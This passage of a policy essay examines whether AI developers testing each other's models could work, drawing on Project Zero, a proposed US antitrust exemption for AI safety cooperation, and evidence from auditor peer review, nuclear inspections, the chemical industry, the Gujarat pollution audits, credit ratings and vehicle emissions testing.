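Musk's own industry offers a better example than the one he chose. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' products. The team reports each flaw privately to the software's maker, which then has 90 days to fix it. If the maker meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. If the maker misses it, the team publishes anyway, although it allows up to 14 more days when a fix is nearly ready. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Since July 2025 the team has also announced, within a week of each report, which product is affected and when the deadline expires.

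Google's Project Zero team has a good record. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022), by Ryan Schoen of Google, covers 376 flaws that the team reported from 2019 to 2021. Software makers had fixed 351 of them, or 93%. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier, and in 2021 only one flaw went unfixed past both the deadline and the grace period. These are Google's own figures, and software makers may have become faster for reasons other than Project Zero's work.

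Project Zero also reported flaws in Google's own products. Schoen counted 84 reports to Apple, 80 to Microsoft and 56 to Google. Google fixed its flaws in 44 days on average, compared with 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the products, because a browser is easier to update than an operating system. The counts make it hard to argue that Project Zero exists only to embarrass competitors, though they don't prove that the team looks equally hard at every company.

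Competitors have still complained. In January 2015 the team published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to fix it. Microsoft had asked the team to wait, and Chris Betz, a senior manager there, wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Google added the 14-day grace period the following month. In 2019 the team described a campaign that had used websites to break into iPhones. Apple had already fixed the flaws and did not dispute them, but it accused Google of exaggerating the scale of the attack. Press reports later indicated that the campaign had also targeted Google's own system, Android, which Google's account had not mentioned. A company's findings about a rival's product can therefore be correct even when its description of them favours the company.

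Google's Project Zero has less scope for abuse than a company that vets rival products before release, because it cannot keep them off the market. Most of the software it examines is already on sale, so a false report would gain Google very little. A company that can delay a rival's launch benefits from the delay even if the problem it reported isn't real. Project Zero also sends the maker enough information to reproduce each flaw, so inventing one would quickly ruin the team's reputation.

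The fixed deadline also makes it harder for competitors to trade favours in secret. If Project Zero could decide case by case how long to wait before publishing a flaw, Microsoft could ask for extra months and offer Google the same in return. Under a published rule, any such favour would be visible. The rule cannot prevent the team from finding a flaw and never reporting it, but Microsoft could not rely on that silence, since other researchers might find the same flaw. Project Zero can also test any product on public sale without permission, so a company that dislikes its findings cannot shut it out. Under Musk's plan, a developer could stop giving its competitors access before launch.

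AI developers could not copy all of this. A software maker can usually fix a specific bug within 90 days, but developers often have no reliable way to remove a dangerous ability from a model, and publishing the instructions for eliciting it could do more harm than keeping them secret. Project Zero also never has to decide whether Windows is safe enough to sell, whereas Musk wants competitors to test models before release so that somebody can decide in time whether they are safe enough.

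### The proposed antitrust exemption

Google can look for flaws in Windows without Microsoft's agreement, but AI companies have to agree before they test each other's unreleased models or hold a model back together. Some of them worry that antitrust law forbids such agreements. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to remove that worry. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, but the bill covers more than that.

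The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create two exemptions. The first lets companies exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks. The second lets them agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI in order to reduce those risks. The bill covers six kinds of risk:

- theft or misuse of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security
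- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that people can no longer properly monitor, control or shut down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- unauthorised access to AI that creates one of them or benefits one of the four countries

Testing a rival's model for such risks would probably fall under the first exemption, because the bill's definition of assistance includes software, data and staff. A joint decision to postpone a model would need the second exemption.

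To claim either exemption in court, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what it did had another purpose. Allied Tube, which wanted both safer buildings and fewer competitors, would presumably have failed this test. A company that receives information must also have internal controls to keep the information from being useful for anything else, such as copying a competitor's model.

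The rules are looser for agreements to delay, where the danger of exclusion is greatest. The bill explicitly denies protection to boycotts, price-fixing and the division of markets only in its rules on exchanging information and assistance. It also doesn't limit agreements on delay to the participants' own models, so two incumbents could try to use it to defend an agreement not to host an entrant's model. They would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand but not wait for approval, and the notice would stay secret. If they proved their good faith and purpose, the Attorney General could stop them only by showing that the agreement was likely to make AI security worse overall, not just that it harmed competition.

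A 1986 federal law protects hospital reviewers from most damages claims only if they give the doctor under review fair notice and a hearing. The AI bill gives no such right to a company whose competitors agree to hold back its model.

Supporters argue that legal uncertainty already prevents useful cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors, cites testimony from Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. He said that because of antitrust concerns, its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and their advice on a specific plan can take months. New guidance would not stop private lawsuits or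 claims under state law. The article cites the example of cybersecurity, where the agencies published reassuring guidance in 2014 but Congress still saw a need for an exemption in 2015.

Much of this evidence comes from companies that would benefit from the exemption, and it supports exempting joint delays more strongly than exempting testing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without any exemption, and OpenAI has since said that it needs no waiver to cooperate on safety. But an agreement to hold back new models looks like an agreement to restrict output, which courts can condemn without asking whether it had a good purpose. The provision for joint delays is therefore the one that companies most need and could most easily abuse.

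Opponents include parts of the Trump administration and senior Republicans, though many of them were responding to requests for a broader antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had asked Congress and regulators for protection to pursue a coordinated slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. At a Senate hearing in September, Ted Cruz accused AI executives of trying to "lock in our monopoly status", and Josh Hawley said he would "absolutely not" agree to an exemption, according to Mark's *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (2026). Outside government, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026)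 called the companies' request a ruse.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published on 17 November 2026, most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a statutory exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they should be allowed to ban competitive bidding because cheap work endangers the public. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says he thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

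The bill has made little visible progress. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) records that it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A companion bill from Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides went to the House Judiciary Committee. PolicyRisk's *S5105* (2026) lists no roll-call votes on the Senate bill. In September, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-November the specialists were still debating whether there should be any exemption.

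Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that a state government can also authorise AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. Under the rulings in the Oregon surgeon's case and the North Carolina dentists' case, the state would have to supervise the companies closely and be able to overrule them, which is more than the federal bill would require.

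## How well have professions and industries reviewed their own members?

Lawsuits mostly involve reviews that went wrong, but three American industries ran review programmes long enough for researchers to study ordinary cases too. Audit firms began reviewing one another in 1977, nuclear utilities began inspecting one another's plants in 1980, and chemical companies adopted a common code of conduct in 1988. The nuclear programme was arguably the most successful, but nuclear power is the least like AI of the three industries.

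### How audit firms reviewed each other

Companies that sell shares to the public must have an independent audit firm check their accounts. After a run of accounting frauds in the 1970s, a congressional inquiry proposed that the government inspect the auditors. The profession's association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), responded in 1977 with a voluntary peer review programme. Its members at first voted against making the reviews compulsory, but they accepted the change in January 1988, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, threatened to start its own inspections (Löhlein 2016, *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*).

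At the time, every firm that audited listed companies had a review every three years. It could choose another audit firm to do the review, as more than 90% did, or ask for a team assembled by the AICPA or a group of firms. Two firms could not review each other, because the AICPA feared they would collude. Under Musk's plan, all the participants would test one another, so such reciprocal reviews would be standard.

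The reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of files to judge whether the firm had sound quality controls and followed them, but they did not redo any audits. Their published opinion was "unmodified" if they found nothing serious, "modified" if they found serious weaknesses, and "adverse" if they found very serious ones. Firms had time to prepare for the visit. In a survey that Löhlein cites, almost half admitted working on the selected files before handing them over, and a fifth had been able to choose which audits the reviewer saw.

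### The review of Enron's auditor

In the autumn of 2001 Deloitte & Touche had almost finished reviewing Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Less than a week before the closing meeting, Enron announced that it would correct four years of accounts. Deloitte then did extra work at four Andersen offices, including the Houston office that had handled Enron. But it did not look at the Enron audits, because the review programme normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit.

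Andersen said Deloitte had looked at 240 of its audits and found reasonable assurance that its quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (Accountancy Age, 2002) reports that Deloitte criticised some of Andersen's paperwork and its communication with clients' audit committees. Deloitte's overall opinion, issued the month after Enron filed for bankruptcy, was still unmodified.

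There is some evidence that Deloitte was not protecting a fellow incumbent. The Public Oversight Board, a private body that supervised the programme, had its own staff spend about 700 hours on the review. They agreed with the verdict, according to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). The exclusion of disputed audits probably explains the verdict better, because it kept even honest reviewers away from the work most likely to be bad. AI developers' lawyers might well ask for a similar exclusion.

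The big accounting firms' treatment of the board that supervised them looks more like capture. In January 2000 the SEC disclosed that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations of the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients. The board began checking whether other large firms had the same problem. That May, the AICPA section that funded the board refused to pay for the work. The firms then agreed to a more limited check, but by January 2002 they still had not handed over documents the board had requested six months earlier. When the SEC's chairman negotiated a new system with the profession without consulting the board, its members voted to disband.

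SEC staff wrote a report on major mistakes in reviews of the five largest accounting firms, but abandoned it after Harvey Pitt became chairman in August 2001, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarised in CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002). Pitt had been a lawyer for all five firms and for the AICPA. The article gave no specific evidence that he cancelled the report, and an SEC spokeswoman said that it "just petered out".

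Congress ended peer review for the auditors of listed companies with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which employs its own inspectors and gets its money mainly from a levy on listed companies. Firms that audit only private companies still review each other.

### Were the reviews any good?

In *The credibility of self-regulation*, Hilary and Lennox (2005) studied 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003, excluding the famous case of Andersen. Over the year after a review, firms whose reviewers found no significant weakness gained about 3.5% more clients on average, while firms with modified or adverse opinions lost 6.8%. There was no such pattern in the year before the reviews, so clients were probably reacting to the opinions and not to something they already knew.

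But clients could have believed reviews that were wrong. The SEC's enforcement cases over misleading accounts are better evidence, and they involved fewer clients of firms with spotless reviews than of other firms. Even this is not conclusive, because the SEC may have used the reviews to decide whom to investigate.

Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009), in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, avoided that problem by using 158 files from a company that insured local and regional audit firms. Firms whose reviewers had reported more weaknesses were more likely to face malpractice claims. The sample is small and includes none of the giant firms, but peer review probably has little influence on whether an injured client sues.

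In *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, however, Gunny and Zhang found no significant link between peer reviews and the quality of clients' reported earnings, though they did find one for the PCAOB's reports of accounting violations.

Reviewers also rarely gave bad opinions. In Hilary and Lennox's sample, 41 of the 1,001 opinions were modified or adverse. Most of the firms that received one, 27 of the 41, had no net change in their number of clients over the next year.

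### Friends and competitors

Hilary and Lennox's most relevant result for Musk's plan is that reviewers who competed with the firm under review gave worse opinions than other reviewers did, after allowing for firm size and several other differences. They counted two firms as competitors if both were national or if their offices were close together. The finding supports Musk's belief that competitors have a motive to find faults.

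The competitors may have found more real faults, or they may have exaggerated. A reviewed firm could protest in a letter to the AICPA, but Hilary and Lennox read all the letters in their sample and found none that disputed the review. This is decent evidence against gross exaggeration, though not proof, because a small firm might rather accept an unfair criticism than quarrel in public.

Anantharaman (2012), in *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation*, compared the last peer review of 407 audit firms with their first PCAOB inspection. Firms that chose their own reviewers, or had reviewers with whom they probably had earlier ties, tended to get peer reviews that were more lenient than the later inspection. Reviewers from the same area as the firm tended to be harsher than the inspectors. They may have wanted to hurt a local competitor, but further analysis suggests that they knew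 more about the firm's business. The firm may also have fixed the faults before the inspectors arrived.

These results do not contradict the evidence that the reviews were informative, since reviews can be informative on average even if some firms get a friend to write theirs. Firms do seem to have looked for friendly reviewers. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, examined 907 cases where they could see whether a firm kept its reviewer. After a modified or adverse opinion, 18 of 26 firms changed reviewers (69%), compared with 283 of 881 after a better one (32%). With only 26 firms in the first group, the 69% figure is imprecise, but chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap.

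Nobody can say how far this applies to the largest firms, which most resemble AI developers. They had only each other as reviewers of similar size, whereas a small firm had hundreds of possible reviewers, many of whom it would never meet again. Deloitte had also reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems. In the 2001–02 round, KPMG gave Ernst & Young an unmodified opinion, while Ernst & Young gave a modified one to McGladrey & Pullen, a smaller national firm. This pattern is consistent with the repeated-review example if incumbents were lenient with each other and strict with smaller competitors. It would also arise if McGladrey had worse controls, and some of the practices it had recently taken over had broken professional standards.

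### What the public board changed

PCAOB inspectors work for the board and are not chosen by the firms they inspect, so they cannot be a firm's friends or competitors in the way peer reviewers could. But the public learned less from their reports. A peer review gave an overall verdict and described weaknesses in a firm's quality controls. A PCAOB report lists faults in particular audits without an overall grade, and the law keeps criticisms of quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within a year. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 PCAOB reports and found no sign that clients moved towards firms with good reports. They attributed the difference from peer review to the lack of an overall grade and of information on quality controls.

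The PCAOB seems to have found the old peer reviews useful. Of the peer-reviewed firms it inspected in 2004, 12% had received a modified or adverse opinion in those reviews. The figure was 3% for the firms it inspected in 2005 and zero after that, which suggests that it started with the firms it suspected were worst.

Later research is more favorable to the PCAOB. Löhlein describes two studies in which clients did leave firms after bad inspection reports, and another in which clients of the four largest firms manipulated their reported profits less after inspections. Nearly half of small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies between 2002 and 2004, and they tended to be the weaker ones. Overall, the evidence suggests that a public inspector can improve audit work even while telling customers less about it. Moving AI tests from competitors to a government body would therefore not by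 itself make the results public.

### Inspections in the nuclear industry

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US utility with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees gives the fullest account of INPO's early years in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

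About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team made up of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities. The team spends about two weeks watching how the plant's employees run and maintain it. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The public never sees the grade, but INPO's president goes through the results with the utilities' chief executives at a private annual meeting. Executives with badly run plants are embarrassed in front of the people whose opinions probably matter most to them. A bad grade can also raise the plant's premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities own together.

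The system depends on secrecy. A public-interest group sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, to obtain INPO reports in its files. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them, partly because companies might stop volunteering such information if it became public. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid, but it also means that outsiders must largely trust that INPO is fair. No researcher has been able to check its grades as thoroughly as Anantharaman checked the auditors' reviews.

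The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of private pressure. INPO had criticised its management for years, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, had done too little in response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had no power to close the plant, but its influence grew after the shutdown. In early 1988 INPO's president sent the company a scathing letter that blamed its top management and found its recovery plan inadequate. The company's chairman and president both left within months, and the plant restarted in 1989.

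Rees credits INPO with much of the improvement in American nuclear safety. Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. But the NRC was also tightening its rules, the utilities were gaining experience, and no plants outside INPO were available for comparison. INPO has also missed serious problems. Neither it nor the NRC caught the corrosion at Davis-Besse in Ohio in time, and in 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

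### Why it worked, and whether AI is similar

Nuclear utilities are unusually exposed to each other's accidents, which is why Rees titled his book *Hostages of Each Other*. The Three Mile Island accident brought new costs and public hostility to companies that had nothing to do with it. Federal law also makes every operator help pay for a severe accident at anyone else's plant, and the bill can now exceed $150 million per reactor.

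The utilities also competed very little in INPO's early years. Most were regional monopolies whose prices the states controlled, so a utility in Georgia gained nothing when one in Pennsylvania had to close a reactor. The Georgia utility's engineers had no commercial reason to exaggerate problems they found when reviewing the Pennsylvania plant, or to keep a useful safety practice to themselves.

Low competition alone would not have made INPO's inspectors speak up. In the earlier example of two incumbents, a reviewer with little to gain from a report was more likely to stay silent. But that silence also depended on the threat of a damaging report in return, and INPO kept its grades confidential, which kept that damage fairly small. The companies also shared the cost of an accident, so concealing problems could be expensive for all of them. This simplifies a complicated institution, but it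 suggests why the inspectors did not just go easy on each other.

Competition may matter less than Rees's account implies. From the late 1990s many US states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found that safety at those reactors did not worsen and improved on some measures. This finding may not apply to AI developers, however, because electricity is the same whoever generates it, and power companies don't win customers by launching a reactor a month before a rival.

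The last factor was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could warn a utility that the NRC would be harsher, and the Peach Bottom case showed that this was true.

AI developers share only some of the conditions that supported peer review among US nuclear utilities through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). An accident at one developer could harm the others to some extent, but they don't jointly pay for accidents. They also compete directly, and their most valuable knowledge is secret. No US regulator licenses frontier models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies set up a safety institute modelled on INPO and separate from the industry's lobbying group. The commission recognised that differences between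 oil companies and nuclear utilities would make INPO harder to copy, and most of those difficulties would be greater for AI.

### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 to restore trust in the industry. Every member had to adopt codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and communication with neighbours. In the early years companies mostly reported on their own progress. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it was reluctant to do so.

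Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using government data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that companies had used membership as cover, because nobody punished them for doing little.

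Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later reached a similar result with a different method. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they compared members' plants with similar non-members' plants between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In a companion paper, however, they estimated that the programme cut accidents by more than two-thirds. Both estimates depend on statistical methods to separate the effect of joining from pre-existing differences between members and non-members, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

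If both results are right, the difference may arise because an explosion at one chemical plant makes the news and damages the whole industry, while a few extra tonnes of emissions mostly harm the people nearby. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that a chemical accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the industry, and that this effect shrank after Responsible Care began. Members therefore had reason to prevent accidents, but they also had some protection from each other's failures. An AI programme could likewise reassure investors and the public more than its results justified, and members might do more to prevent highly visible failures than harms that are harder to trace.

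In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require certification by outside auditors, and the requirement took effect over the next few years. King and Lenox's data end in 1996 and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's in 2001, so neither study could test whether certification helped. Research on the later period is sparser and more difficult, because all members had to be certified at about the same time, which leaves no uncertified members for comparison, and other policies on pollution and plant security were changing too. It would be a mistake to cite the older studies as evidence against the certified programme, or to assume that certification fixed it.

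### Comparing the programmes

The table describes peer review of listed companies' auditors before 2002, INPO in the years Rees studied, and Responsible Care before certification.

| | Accounting | Nuclear power | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Orders to fix faults; rarely, expulsion; some loss of clients | Embarrassment before other executives; higher insurance premiums | Almost none in practice |
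| Publicity | Published opinions | Secret grades, known to other utilities' chief executives | Little information on individual companies |
| Competition between members | Direct, but reviewers were often not competitors | Very little | Direct in many products |
| Government backstop | The SEC could inspect the files, but rarely intervened | The NRC could close a plant | Regulators enforced pollution and safety law, but not the code |

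With only three programmes that differ in many ways, nobody can isolate the effect of any one row. The case for sanctions is still fairly strong, because a comparison within a single kind of programme supports it. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash examined four trade associations' environmental programmes. The forestry programme, which expelled companies that did not comply, attracted cleaner members, while Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones.

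Published opinions helped clients choose between auditors, but they also gave a firm with a bad opinion a reason to find a more lenient reviewer, which weakens the case for publicity. INPO avoided this problem because a utility could not choose another inspector, and it put pressure on executives without making its grades public. That secrecy would be hard to defend for AI, because customers and governments deciding whether to use a model cannot rely on a grade that only the developers have seen.

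Competition made auditors better critics of each other, at least among smaller firms, so not every review programme needs the lack of competition found in nuclear power. Competition does make a neutral check on the reviews more important. The PCAOB provided one for Anantharaman, but only years later, which would be far too late for a company waiting to release a model.

INPO differs most clearly from the other two in having a government backstop. Audit firms could withhold money and documents from their supervisor for almost two years before Congress replaced the system, and by then Enron's investors had lost their savings. Philadelphia Electric could also ignore its reviewers for years, but it had to obey a government order to shut down.

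## What changes when the tested company chooses, pays or employs the tester?

American audit firms were about twice as likely to change peer reviewers after a bad review as after a good one. We cannot tell from this what the reviewers would have written if the firms had not been able to choose them. The best evidence on that question comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

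### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to be audited every year by a private auditor whom they choose and pay. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator can order the factory to close or have its electricity cut off.

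The court that set up this system saw the conflict of interest, so it barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences. These rules achieved little. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator believed the reports were inaccurate and barely used them.

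Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
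- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, which covered the cost of doing the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These were the backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

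Late in the second year, the same colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand that checks were possible. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The first row of the table is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings vary.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the auditor's reading and the backcheck | −0.30 | about −0.09 |
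| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that backchecks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors typically invented a figure just below the limit that would not attract attention. They reported that 93% of factories met the limit for chimney dust, but the backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system removed most, but not all, of this false reporting.

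In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution when the factory had neither chosen nor paid them, so the improvement was not caused by better auditors.

The factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. The drop was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This pattern fits the way the regulator punished offenders. It seldom threatened to close factories slightly over a limit, but it usually threatened closure or cut off power when factories exceeded the limit more than tenfold. The size of the average drop is less certain, because a few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of it. Capping their readings reduces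 the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

### Which part of the reform worked?

Nobody knows how much each part of the reform contributed, because every factory in the new system got all the parts together. With only 473 factories, the researchers could not have tested the parts separately.

Under the new system, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy began to affect their pay. Backchecks may also have helped independently, since auditors reported more accurately when their clients under the old system had recently been backchecked. Neither comparison was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. Higher pay alone probably did little, because firms working under both systems still under-reported under the old one despite the extra income.

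Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, even with some backchecks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment did not test it. A regulator that copied only the backchecks could not count on similar results.

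The experiment lasted only two years, and backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors too. The researchers estimate a cost of about $1,300 per factory and a benefit of about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative.

### Who pays for a credit rating

In Gujarat, factories both chose and paid their auditors, so the experiment cannot show which did more harm. The history of credit ratings isolates the effect of payment better. A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to buy these ratings, but Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970, and its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

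Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged borrowers. After S&P also began charging borrowers, the difference disappeared. A general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

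According to a summary by Jiang and colleagues, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved issuers about 0.1 percentage points in interest. The ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same change and found that agencies paid by borrowers predicted default better and earlier than agencies paid by investors. A borrower that pays an agency may show it confidential information. Both findings could be right if payment brought the agencies better information and also made them more lenient toward their most valuable customers. The same could happen when an AI developer pays an outside evaluator, because the contract may give the evaluator access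 that an unpaid critic would not get.

Having someone other than the tested company pay can also create a new bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the interests of their investor clients, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. A competitor that pays its own staff to test a developer's model is in much the same position as an investor who has bet against the developer.

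### Testers who compete for customers

Many US states require regular emissions tests for cars and license private garages to do them. In New York the state fixes the price of the test, so a garage can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 New York facilities from 2007 to 2010. Cars passed 93% of the time, and each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised that rate by just under 0.1 percentage points, or roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that should fail.

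Such a small difference could have many causes, but several details point to cheating. Competitors had no such effect on facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, because looser rules for those cars made it easier for a mechanic to erase a fault from the car's computer and still pass the car. Newly opened facilities also responded to competition more strongly than established ones. Strict facilities risked losing business, since drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

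The effect can be much larger where testers start out with no competitors. In Chile, the government decides how many companies may test cars in each area. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) used more than 15 million inspections of older cars to study what happened when the government let in another company. The existing companies' pass rates rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their pass rate on the emissions part of the inspection rose from 90% to about 95%, so they rejected half as many polluting cars as before. Pass rates began to rise about six months before the new company opened, perhaps because the existing companies wanted a reputation for easy passes. Air pollution in the affected areas increased by about 20%.

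The rise was steepest where only one company had previously operated, and further competitors added little. This probably explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already had plenty of competition. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many testing companies, they also found almost no effect.

They recommend having a single testing company in each area or, failing that, assigning each driver to a company, which is close to what the Gujarat experiment did. Under either arrangement, a driver whose car fails unfairly cannot easily get a second opinion. This matters more for AI than for cars, because a rival developer stands to gain from an unfair failure, while a garage gains little.

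### The people on the audit team

Western brands often send auditors to check working conditions in their suppliers' factories, and either the brand or the factory pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company did all of them, and the brand nearly always decided who would pay, so the data come close to separating the effect of who pays from the effect of who chooses.

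Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit (about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5). They recorded 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. The team's makeup mattered about as much as who paid. All-female teams recorded about 5% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more. Teams with better-trained members also recorded more.

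These figures come from comparing different audits of the same factories, which rules out many other explanations. But nobody repeated the audits, so a longer list of violations could mean that auditors noticed more or that they recorded more trivial problems. Choosing the tester may do more damage than paying them, given the modest 8% here and how badly auditors behaved in Gujarat when factories did both. This is only a guess, because the two studies measured different things in different industries.

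*The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, a review by two of the same researchers, Short and Toffel, also found that monitors were more lenient when they had a long relationship with a client or faced more competition. It adds that the chance to sell the client other services is a further temptation.

### Boeing's employees and the FAA

A tester who works for the tested company depends on it even more than a paid auditor does. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of aircraft designs on its behalf, because it does not have enough engineers to check everything. The FAA used to appoint each of these employees, and they reported to it. Under a broader arrangement that Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose and managed them itself. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually did this work, supervised by an FAA office of about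 45 people.

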